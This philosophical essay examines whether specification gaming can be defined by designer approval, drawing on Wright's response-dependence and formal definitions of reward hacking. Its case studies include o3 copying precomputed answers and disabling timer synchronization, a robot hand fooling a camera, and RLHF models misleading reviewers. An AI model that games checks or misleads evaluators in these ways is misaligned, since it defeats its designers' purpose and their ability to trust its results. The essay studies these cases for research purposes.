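# Circularity and designer-error objections to defining specification gaming by designer approval

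## What the designer-approval definition says

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour in which an AI system scores well on a task without doing what the people who set the task wanted. It occurs in toy simulations, video games and current coding assistants. Almost every published definition refers to somebody's wishes or intentions, and the difficulties with the concept begin with this reference.

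In a standard example, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, which is computed by a *reward function*, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Rewarding only a finished stack did not work, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks anything. So the team added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by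 flipping the brick over.

In *Specification gaming*, an often-cited post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell the case with a red brick and a blue one. The reward increased with the height of the red brick's bottom face, so turning the brick upside down raised the reward.

The intended outcome was a red brick on a blue brick, and the reward function was an attempt to express that outcome as a number. The *specification* includes the reward function and everything else that defines success for the system, including tests, written instructions and the environment (here, a physics simulator with two bricks in it). An *exploit* is a way of scoring well that uses a gap between the specification and the intended outcome.

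### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Go players learn early to play this kind of move on the third or fourth line, and DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, includes two recollections from inside the company. David Silver, who was in Seoul, remembered players wondering whether the human operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where the colleague narrating the match stopped short and everyone there spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals now study its style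 of play.

Both the flip and the move surprised the people who had built the systems, and both did well by the measure those people had set. Only the flip is called gaming, so surprise can't be what distinguishes them. The training process doesn't distinguish them either, since optimization, as Dharna and colleagues put it, does not distinguish "between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole".

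Krakovna and colleagues discuss the same two cases and explain that the specification was right for Go and wrong for Lego. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper on a training method meant to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, agree that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The reward measured wins, which is what DeepMind wanted. This explanation seems correct but incomplete, because a specification is right or wrong only relative to what its designer wanted. In most tasks, nobody can tell from the specification alone whether it is right. Krakovna and colleagues concede this. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum between the flipped brick and Move 37, and they write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

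Some real cases do fall in the middle. DeepMind researchers and Swiss plasma physicists trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable, partly by using coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, who had also worked on the Lego arm, the physicists agreed that the controller had found a new control strategy and asked the team please not to use it again. (Riedmiller's own comment, which Dharna and colleagues quote, was "That's really cool.")

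Krakovna and colleagues themselves point out that the verdict on the same behaviour can change with the aim. Someone who uses Atari games to test a learning algorithm wants to know whether the algorithm can reach the objective it was given. For that person it is "unimportant" whether the agent used a loophole, and gaming is even "a good sign", since the agent has found a new way to meet the literal specification. For someone who wants stacked bricks, gaming is a problem. One team can have both aims. Popov and colleagues were testing an algorithm to find out whether real robots could learn this way, and they listed the flip among their "unexpected failure cases".

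### Definitions that appeal to intent

The appeal to intent dates back to at least 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues described reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. They added that this strategy is as valid as any other from the agent's point of view, so it is a fault only in relation to what the designer meant. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

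Recent work follows the same pattern. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for catching coding agents that cheat, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) write of optimizing a reward "at the expense of the designer's intent". For its experiments on current models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a working definition that counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and is "unintended by a model's developers or users".

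These wordings are not equivalent. "Unintended", read literally, is too broad, because nobody at DeepMind intended Move 37 in particular. A word closer to *unwanted* would work better, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write "undesired" elsewhere in the same paper. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires a strategy that is both "unexpected and undesirable". Move 37 was unexpected but not undesirable. Farquhar and colleagues give the most careful version, defining reward hacking as getting high reward "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood".

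### The definition as an if-and-only-if claim

Tightened into a single claim, the idea is this:

> A solution games a specification if and only if it scores well on the specification and the designer would reject it.

This is the *designer-approval definition*. The *designer* is whoever sets the specification, which may be the company that trained the model, the author of a benchmark, a business that deploys the model or a user typing a request. None of the authors above words the definition exactly this way, though Farquhar and colleagues say something close to it.

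Under this definition, a high-scoring solution is gaming if the designer would reject it and not if the designer would accept it. This holds even if the designer would reject it for poor reasons or accept it after noticing very little. What the system knew is also irrelevant. The Lego arm had no idea what a stack was for, whereas a language model may know perfectly well that it is cheating, but both are gaming if the designer would reject their solutions.

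The sentence also leaves much unspecified, including how much the designer knows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3's program searched the running process for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronization that the timer relied on, so the routine appeared to take almost no time. A designer who saw only the output and the measured time would be delighted, but one who read the code would reject it. The words "if they understood" refer to the second designer, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough.

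Whether designers approve of a move also depends on when they are asked. In the first ten minutes after Move 37, the people in DeepMind's London office might not have had a verdict on it. One could reply that they had approved it before the match, since they wanted AlphaGo to win by legal moves and this was a legal move that helped it win. But then they approved the win, and the move only as a means to it.

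The definition also needs to specify whether the designer approves the outcome or the action. In the tokamak case, the physicists got the stable plasma they wanted but rejected the way the controller achieved it. If gaming is judged by the intended outcome, as Krakovna and colleagues do, the controller did not game the specification, unless the intended outcome implicitly included an undamaged reactor. If it is judged by the action, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do, the controller probably did.

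Failed attempts raise a similar problem. In one set of programming tasks, the models often wrongly assumed that they had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR chose to count this as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. Under the if-and-only-if claim, these attempts aren't gaming, because they gained no points.

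The definition also depends on who counts as the designer. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. According to Rogero's summary, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix rather than working one out. A benchmark author who wants to measure problem-solving has good reason to reject those solutions, but a user with a broken program may be satisfied with the known fix. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued that an agent must understand its user's intentions if it is to produce more moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 and fewer degenerate solutions. The paper explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should follow when it serves several people.

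### Training rewards and prompted tasks

Two common situations each have a usual answer to who the designer is, and the answers differ. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that are both called reward hacking.

In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, a model in training earns high reward through a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Examples include the Lego flip and a chatbot that learns to flatter because the model scoring its answers gives flattery higher scores than the developers intended. Diagnosing this requires looking at the reward function that actually trained the model. The essay describes it as high reward under the function in use, the *proxy reward*, but not under a *true reward* that would express what the developers want, to the extent that one can be defined. The same contrast underlies the formal definition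 of reward hacking.

In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task given to it in a prompt. The o3 routine is an example. Task gaming can happen outside training, and METR notes in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR takes the cheating as evidence of a habit the models picked up in training, where it was rewarded. That is plausible, and cheating in training and task gaming often occur together, but the essay lists other causes of task gaming, including training on documents *about* reward hacking and training in which every outcome label is correct.

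Under the designer-approval definition, training rewards and prompted tasks differ mainly in whose verdict counts. For a training reward, it is the developer's. For a prompted task, it is normally that of the user or the evaluator who wrote the prompt. The phrase "developers or users" covers both cases but causes a problem when the two disagree. If a user enjoys a flattering answer that the developer would disown, the "or", read literally, makes one objection sufficient, so the answer is gaming even though the person who asked for it is content. The if-and-only-if version gives no result until someone specifies which of the two is the designer.

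### Why people want it, and the charges against it

With all these gaps, the definition is still attractive, mainly because people can apply it. A score alone cannot reveal gaming, since an exploit is by its nature something that scores well. A person who knows what the task was for can often tell at a glance. METR's staff read suspicious runs by hand. Gabor and colleagues checked automated detectors against human review and found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Even the offending model can often predict the verdict: when METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. (Knowing the verdict did not stop it. On another task, METR added a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and o3 still planned to cheat in 19 of 20 runs, against 16 of 20 without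 the request.)

The definition also takes the purpose of the task into account. People write reward functions and tests because they want something, and Amodei and colleagues describe formal objectives as attempts to capture that informal intent. A student who copies a classmate's homework hands in the right answers but defeats the teacher's purpose, which was for the student to learn. Relying on the designer's verdict also explains why the same loophole can be a nuisance to a roboticist and useful to someone testing an algorithm.

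Critics can raise four objections to the designer-approval definition. The first is that it is circular, because if "gaming" simply means "high-scoring and rejected", designers cannot cite gaming as their reason for rejecting a solution. The second is that designers sometimes mistakenly accept a solution that defeats their own purpose or reject one that serves it, and the definition counts each such mistake as a correct classification. The third is that designers never formed a view about many of the solutions a system might find, so there may be no verdict to consult. The fourth is that a designer may approve or reject a solution for profit or convenience, and whether it counts as gaming would then depend on what suits the designer.

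## Checking whether the definition is circular

Suppose a roboticist discards the brick-flipping arm and a colleague asks why. She says it gamed the reward. The colleague asks what makes the flip gaming, and she says that she would reject it. This explanation is circular, so the colleague has learned nothing about the arm.

The simplest charge of circularity against the designer-approval definition is that it leads to this circle of reasons. Critics could instead mean by "circular" that nobody can check the designer's verdict, because under the definition no other fact could show it to be wrong. Or they could mean that approval is one more measure that a system can learn to satisfy, so a definition based on approval repeats the original problem with a new score. The circle of reasons is easy to break. The lack of a check is a real drawback, and the objection to approval as a measure depends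 on which approval the definition refers to.

### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro consider the proposal that an act is pious if all the gods love it. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. He points out that a thing is "carried" only because somebody carries it, and likewise "loved by the gods" only because the gods love it. But the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, so being pious can't be the same as being loved by the gods, even if the two always go together.

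Miller, in *Euthyphro Dilemma*, points out that the same question arises outside religion, for any theory that bases morality on the responses of some group of people. The philosopher Crispin Wright turned it into a general tool, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains in detail. Socrates and Euthyphro accept the same if-and-only-if statement but disagree about what Wright calls the "order of determination", which is whether the gods' responses *track* a fact that holds anyway or *constitute* it. Wright's standard examples are shape and colour. A square tile is square whoever looks at it, and good eyesight just helps people find that out. Whether the tile is red, on Wright's account, depends on how normal people judge it in normal light. Philosophers call concepts like red *response-dependent*.

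The roboticist's reasoning was circular because she gave both answers at once. Her first reply used gaming to explain the rejection, and her second used the rejection to explain the gaming. Either explanation could be true without the other. Anyone who defines gaming by designer approval sides with Euthyphro, because they hold that the designer's rejection is what makes a behavior gaming. They must then give some other reason why the designer rejects it.

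### Wright's conditions

Wright proposed four conditions for deciding whether judgments constitute a fact or only track it. He applies them to statements of this form:

> If the conditions for judging are good, then a thing is red if and only if the observer judges it to be red.

The clause about good conditions comes first because of a puzzle about chameleons. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Somebody has to turn on the light to judge its colour, and in the light it turns green. If "red" meant "would look red in good light", the chameleon would not be red in the dark, although it is. An AI system that behaves well only when it detects an inspection raises the same puzzle, because the designer would see different behaviour from what happens when nobody is looking. Wright's formulation avoids the puzzle by leaving out every case in which the good conditions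 don't hold, so it doesn't settle whether a run that nobody examines is gaming.

The most important of the four conditions here is that the good conditions must be stated *substantively*. For colour, Wright requires that the object is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, that the light is that of a cloudy summer noon, and that the observer has normal eyesight, is paying attention and knows what "red" means. He does not allow "whatever it takes to get the colour right", because that would make the statement trivially true. For example, it is trivially true that a number is prime if and only if a mathematician who has whatever it takes to recognize primes would call it prime, but that doesn't make primes depend on mathematicians.

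The phrase "if they understood", from Farquhar and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, is empty if it means understanding whatever one needs to understand to recognize reward hacking. Specifying what the designer must understand would give it content. For instance, the definition could require that the designer has watched the whole run, read the code and learned what the reward function measures. Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, specifies conditions of this kind for jokes. Suppose a joke is funny if the comedian John Cleese would find it funny. He would have to catch all the references and not be very drunk, distracted or under threat of violence, and each of these conditions can be stated without mentioning funniness.

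The requirement that nobody and nothing has deceived the designer is hard to spell out. Wright has a similar difficulty with intentions. People are normally the authorities on what they intend, except when they deceive themselves, but they can do that in endless ways, so "no self-deception" comes close to meaning "whatever it takes" for them to be right. He therefore presumes that there is no self-deception until evidence of it appears, such as a clash between what people say they intend and what they do. A designer could likewise presume that a solution is what it appears to be, but this is riskier because training on approval can favour solutions that hide the evidence of deception.

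The good conditions also must not presuppose the answer. To judge an object's shape, one has to look from several sides and assume that the shape stays the same in between, which presupposes that the object has a shape before anyone judges it. Wright thinks several observers looking at once might avoid this problem. The problem is worse for moral judgments, such as Wright's example that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge of the remark has to know the facts, reason correctly, pay attention and be morally suitable, and nobody can say who is morally suitable without relying on moral facts.

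The definition is also circular if gaming is whatever a *sensible* designer would reject and "sensible" means able to tell real solutions from tricks. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe defends a response-based theory of morality built on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, and he too rules out defining good conditions for judging as those in which judges get the right results, "on pain of circularity". Requiring the designer to know the rules of Go or read code for a graphics processor doesn't make the definition circular, because neither skill presupposes a list of which solutions are gaming.

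The definition has more trouble meeting Wright's remaining two conditions. One is that anybody who has the concept can know the statement to be true just by thinking about it. Red meets this condition, but shape doesn't, because a ruler measurement takes precedence over how a shape looks, and people had to learn from experience that careful looking agrees with measurement. Gaming partly meets it. The position of a brick is like a shape, in that a designer who believes she sees a stack from a poor camera angle can be corrected by checking the simulator's record of the coordinates, but no instrument can be used to correct her about whether she wanted a stack.

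The other is that nothing explains the match between judgment and fact better than the judgment making the fact so. Pain fails this condition, since people are right about whether they are in pain because they feel it directly. A critic can say something similar about the METR staff who read o3's program and rejected it. On this view, the gaming was already in the code and the staff found it. If that is the best explanation, their verdict depended on the gaming, and the designer-approval definition is wrong to make the gaming depend on the verdict.

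### Rejecting a solution without the concept of gaming

The best reply is that METR's staff found a program that returned an answer the scoring system had already computed, and they could recognize this without the concept of gaming. In the same way, the roboticist can reject the flipped brick because the red brick is not on top of the blue one. She needs to know only what bricks are, what "on top of" means and what she wanted. On this reply, the definition is not circular, because the designer rejects the solution for the brick's position, and the solution counts as gaming because she rejects it.

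Moral philosophers have a version of this reply. Kawall defends the view that an action is right if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right. One objection is that such observers would only be noticing a rightness that was already there. Kawall answers, borrowing from the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, that the observers can respond to ordinary features of the action instead. Somebody choosing between jokes and insults can prefer jokes because they give pleasure, even if there is no prior fact about which is better. Miller reports a religious version with the same structure, in which God forbids the torture of innocent children because it is unloving, and God's command then makes it wrong.

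Critics have a reply, which Miller also sets out. If reasons explain God's command, then perhaps those reasons, and not God, make the act wrong. Critics could likewise argue that if the position of the brick explains the designer's rejection, gaming can be defined by the brick's position without mentioning the designer.

One answer is that the reasons often conflict, and somebody has to weigh them. In the tokamak case, the stable plasma was a reason to accept the controller's solution and the strain on the machine was a reason to reject it. The measurements didn't settle how much strain was too much for a given gain in stability, so the physicists had to decide. In the Lego case, all the reasons count against the flip, but the brick's position is one of them only because somebody wanted a stack.

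This reply breaks the circle of reasons, but it doesn't fully answer the critic who says that verdicts track something. A designer who checks whether one brick is on top of the other is tracking whether the solution serves her purpose. The purpose itself is up to her, in roughly the way that Wright thinks a person's intentions are. So gaming depends on the designer at least through her purpose. The strict if-and-only-if definition also makes it depend on her verdict about each solution.

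### Weeds

A concept can be useless even if it isn't circular, but it seems that "whatever the designer would reject" can be informative, as the word "weed" is. On the simplest definition, a weed is a plant growing where somebody does not want it. A gardener pulls up a dandelion because it is crowding the lettuces, and can want it gone without first thinking of it as a weed. Yet a neighbour who hears the gardener call it a weed learns that the gardener wants it out and will probably not mind if the neighbour removes it.

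Concepts like this can also support research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* uses "weed" and "vermin" as examples of classes that exist only because of human interests, although each species in them is a natural kind that scientists can investigate. Dandelions spread the same way in the gardens of people who like them. Likewise, an engineer can study how a reward computed from the wrong point on an object leads a robot arm to turn the object over, or how programs come to read answers left in memory. The findings hold whether or not a particular designer minds the behaviour, because the designer's attitude determines only whether it counts as gaming.

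Weed scientists don't define weeds only by what the gardener wants. The Weed Science Society of America's new definition, which WSSA (2016) presented as a distillation of the many already in circulation, covers plants that cause economic losses, ecological damage or health problems for people or animals, and any plant that "is undesirable where it is growing". The last clause depends on what the gardener wants, but under the others a plant whose pollen makes the neighbours ill is a weed even if the gardener planted it and loves it. The comparison with weeds shows that a concept based on what somebody wants can be informative, but not that people who work with such a concept are content to base it on that alone.

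### A verdict that nobody can correct

Under the designer-approval definition, a behavior stops being gaming if the designer comes to approve of it, just as a gardener's daisies stop being weeds if he comes to like them. Nobody would say the gardener has discovered that they never were weeds, since he has only changed his mind. The drawback of defining gaming this way is that the designer can no longer be wrong about what counts as gaming.

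The history of psychiatry shows why this is a serious problem for a concept that people use to criticize. Until the 1970s, the dominant view among psychiatrists was that homosexuality is a mental illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the classification changed after lobbying on moral grounds, without any new discovery about the people concerned. Philosophers who think that disease requires a real bodily or mental malfunction say the change corrected an error, because psychiatrists came to see that they had not been following their own principles. But if the profession's verdict had *constituted* the illness, homosexuality would have been an illness until the profession changed its mind, and there would have been no error to correct.

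The general worry is an old one in the philosophy of language. In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright grants that the notions of truth and error collapse unless the proper use of a word can differ from how people are inclined to use it. But he doubts that only a realist can make this distinction, and he mentions Wittgenstein's comparison with character. A person's character is just how they tend to behave, yet a single action can still be out of character. Similarly, if a designer rejects nineteen flipped bricks and accepts the twentieth, the last verdict is out of line with her own practice, and we can call it a mistake without appealing to anything beyond her verdicts.

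The definition can also be repaired by adding substantive conditions of judgment, such as having read the code. A designer who has not read it can then be wrong, because her verdict doesn't count. Another repair is to tie the verdict to a time. Wright holds that colours depend on the judgments of people with the eyesight people actually have, so tomatoes would still be red if everybody became colour-blind tomorrow. Similarly, the definition could rely on what the designer wanted when she set the task, so that a later change of heart would not turn last year's honest solution into gaming.

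None of this helps when a designer is well informed and consistent but still wrong. Suppose she wants stacked bricks because the next machine picks up stacks, and she rejects every slightly askew stack even after seeing that machine handle them well. Under the definition, an arm that earns a high score with an askew stack has gamed its specification. Most people would say instead that she is being fussy and the arm did its job.

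One could try to fix this by defining gaming as what the designer would *rightly* reject. Kawall discusses and tentatively accepts an argument by Nick Zangwill against this move. If the responses have to be warranted, whatever warrants them explains why something is gaming, and the responses add nothing to the explanation. For example, if a rejection is right because the solution fails to serve the task's purpose, then gaming is a failure to serve the purpose, and the designer's verdict is evidence of it. That may well be a better definition, but it no longer defines gaming by designer approval. One could instead improve the designer's knowledge or character, but the philosopher David Enoch has questioned why anyone who thinks responses constitute the facts should want to improve the responder.

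### The formal definition

Mathematics might seem to offer a way out, since a formula does not mention anyone's approval. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon. They start from a *policy*, which is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation, or how likely it is to do each thing. For a given reward function, every policy π has a value J(π), the total reward it can expect to collect (usually with later rewards counting for less). With two reward functions, a proxy and a true one, each policy has two values. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

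> J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

An example with invented numbers for the Lego arm shows how this works. In it, the proxy rewards the height of the red brick's bottom face, and we compare two policies.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward if the designer wants a stack | True reward if the designer wants only height |
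|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the bricks honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flip the red brick | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

For the designer who wants a stack, switching from stacking to flipping raises the proxy reward from 0.7 to 1.0 and lowers the true reward from 0.7 to 0, so the pair is hackable. The true reward can also fall gradually as the proxy reward rises. An arm that flips the brick in a fraction *p* of its attempts and stacks it in the rest earns a proxy reward of 0.7 + 0.3*p* and a true reward of 0.7 − 0.7*p*. At *p* = 0.5, these are 0.85 and 0.35.

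Now suppose the designer wants only height, perhaps because she is testing whether a learning algorithm can raise a number. The arm, the simulator and the reward function are unchanged, but flipping is worth 1.0 on the true reward as well. No change of policy raises one value and lowers the other, so flipping is no longer a hack.

Skalse and colleagues give an example in which a proxy becomes hackable when the owner's values change. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, the proxy is safe. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), while the owner now prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

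The definition is not circular, because it takes the true reward as given and derives hackability from it. But it doesn't specify where the true reward comes from, or even which of the two rewards is the true one. Skalse and colleagues point out that the definition is symmetric. If we swap the labels in the first Lego case, so that height becomes the true reward and stacking the proxy, the pair is still hackable, but the offending change is now the one from flipping to honest stacking. Only someone who knows what the arm was for can tell which reward is the true one. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes this dependence explicit by listing an assumed true reward among the things that reward hacking is a property of, alongside the model and its training reward.

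The choice of true reward matters more because hackability is so common. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. (With a finite list of policies, less trivial exceptions always exist.) They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. They also conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, may perfectly express the wish for clean dishes but will invariably be hackable when measured against everything the household cares about. Whether washing the dishes at the expense of something else counts as hacking therefore depends on whether the designer's "true reward" was meant to cover only clean dishes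 or everything the household cares about.

Later definitions are less strict but need the same input. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), compare a system with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If honest stacking is the base policy in the Lego example, the flip is hacking because it earns a true reward of 0, while stacking earns 0.7. As before, the flip isn't hacking if the designer wants only height. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that certain reward functions are not hackable. Such proofs are sound and useful whoever supplies the true reward, but a designer can't use them to find out that she has supplied the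 wrong one.

### When approval is the training reward

The formal version also makes it easier to state the objection that approval is itself a measure. Many systems learn from human ratings. Suppose a rater watches short videos of the arm and gives 1.0 to a brick that only looks stacked on camera and 0.7 to a real but untidy stack. If the true reward is whatever the designer approves of, and the designer is the rater, then the proxy and the true reward are the same function. They can't rank two policies in opposite orders, so no hack is possible. By definition, a system trained on the designer's approval could never game its specification, even if it only made bricks look stacked.

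Researchers who work on the problem don't treat the learned reward as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues, for example, conclude that reward functions learned from human feedback and similar data are "almost certainly hackable", which makes sense only if the two differ.

In reply, the defender can distinguish the rating that someone gives after watching a few seconds of video from the verdict that the same person would give after walking round the table. The designer-approval definition has to refer to the verdict. The camera trick is then gaming because it earns a good rating but would not earn a favorable verdict. The substantive conditions of judgment are most useful here, because without them nothing separates the approval that defines gaming from the approval that a system can learn to collect.

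This reply has a limit, because developers who notice the camera trick may start to train on the better-informed verdict, using raters who walk round the table. That verdict then becomes the measure, and a solution that deceives even those raters will count as gaming only if the definition refers to a still better-informed verdict. A defender can end the series by specifying how much information is enough, but then a solution that raters with that much information would approve is not gaming, even if it does something they would not notice.

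Kawall describes two characters, Alicia and Brandi, who both try to win the approval of saints such as the Buddha. Alicia wants to do what is right, and she believes that what is right is what saints would approve of. Brandi wants saints to like her. Alicia would stop if she learned that the saints' approval had nothing to do with rightness, but Brandi would carry on. Training on ratings has no equivalent of Alicia's reason to stop. It strengthens whatever the raters approve of, just as much when their approval is no longer connected to the task's purpose.

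### A test for the designer's reason

A person classifying a solution can guard against circular reasons by checking whether the designer can state her reason for rejecting it without the words "gaming", "exploit" or "unintended". She should also avoid near-synonyms such as "cheating" and "hack", and the phrase "against the spirit of the task" unless she explains what that spirit was.

The familiar cases pass this check. The red brick is not on the blue one, and o3's program would have nothing to copy in ordinary use. A programming benchmark's designer can say that looking up a fix doesn't show whether a model can work one out.

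A designer fails the circularity check if her only objection to a behavior is that she didn't intend it, because the same was true of Move 37. Current definitions make this failure easy. Dharna and colleagues describe reward hacking as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", and they divide the cases into those with a flawed reward signal and those in which the environment has glitches or omissions. This division helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it doesn't explain why the behavior should be rejected. Somebody must already have a reason to reject the behavior before an omission in the environment counts as a fault. For example, AlphaGo's environment had no rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line, such as Move 37, and nobody wanted to add one.

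A designer's reason for rejecting a behavior can pass the circularity test and still be a poor reason. For example, someone at DeepMind could have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37 when it was played because strong players don't play there. That reason isn't circular, since it doesn't mention gaming or intentions. But if DeepMind had adopted it and stood by it after AlphaGo won, Move 37 would have counted as specification gaming under the designer-approval definition.

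## Checking whether the designer was mistaken, deceived or undecided

Anyone who rejected Move 37 because strong players avoid such moves would have been wrong about what helps to win at Go. Designers can also misunderstand what a system did, or want something that isn't worth having. The designer-approval definition can handle some of these mistakes but not all. A separate problem arises when the designer has made no mistake because she never thought about the case.

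### What a designer can be wrong about

Some mistakes are about the system's behaviour, as when a designer sees only the measured time of o3's graphics routine and approves it. The definition can correct this mistake without being changed, because it depends on whether she would reject the actual solution, and she has approved a different one that doesn't exist. Once she reads the code, she will reject the routine by the standard she had all along.

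A designer can also know exactly what the system did but misjudge whether it serves her goal. Suppose the roboticist rejects askew stacks before she has seen that the next machine can handle them. Once she sees that it can, she will probably start accepting them. If the definition uses her verdict today, the askew stack counts as gaming. Her mistake is corrected only if the definition uses the verdict she would give after seeing the consequences. Neither version fixes the mistake if she still rejects askew stacks after seeing the machine handle them.

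Finally, the goal itself can be a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues mention King Midas, who asks that whatever he touches turn to gold and then finds that this includes his food. A different Midas might want even his food to be gold, and still want this as he starves. His wish is terrible, but nothing has gamed it, because he gets exactly what he wished for. A defender of the definition can accept this result, since "gaming" describes a mismatch between a score and a purpose, and people have other words for bad purposes. For example, a program that opens a safe for a burglar does harm without gaming the burglar's specification.

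However, whether a designer is mistaken about her goal or her means depends on which of her purposes is considered, because people usually want one thing for the sake of another. The Midas of the myth presumably wanted gold in order to be rich, and wanted to be rich in order to live well. His gift got him gold but did not help him live well. Anyone classifying a solution therefore has to decide which of the designer's purposes counts before asking whether she made a mistake. Otherwise a critic could call any unwelcome success gaming by appealing to a more distant purpose.

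### Accepting a solution that defeats the purpose

A *false approval* occurs when a designer accepts a solution that defeats her own purpose. The arm that made bricks look stacked on camera was an invented example, but a simulated robot hand did something similar in 2017. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, researchers wanted to train the hand to grasp objects without writing a reward function, so a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only available angle. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

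The definition easily handles this false approval. The evaluators wanted the hand to hold the object both before and after the fix. They were wrong only about what the hand was doing, and a better view was enough to correct them.

Text and computer programs are harder to check at a glance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train one model to predict human ratings and then train a second model to earn high predicted ratings. The team used two small language models, with about seven billion parameters each, and two tasks:

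- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, whom the team had hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run tests of their own.

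The team sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the reviewers' verdicts with answers from people who had no time limit, or with the programming benchmark's full set of tests.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to this kind of question | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
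| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier version of the model wrote one that passed 58.3%. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models may be fooled in the same way.

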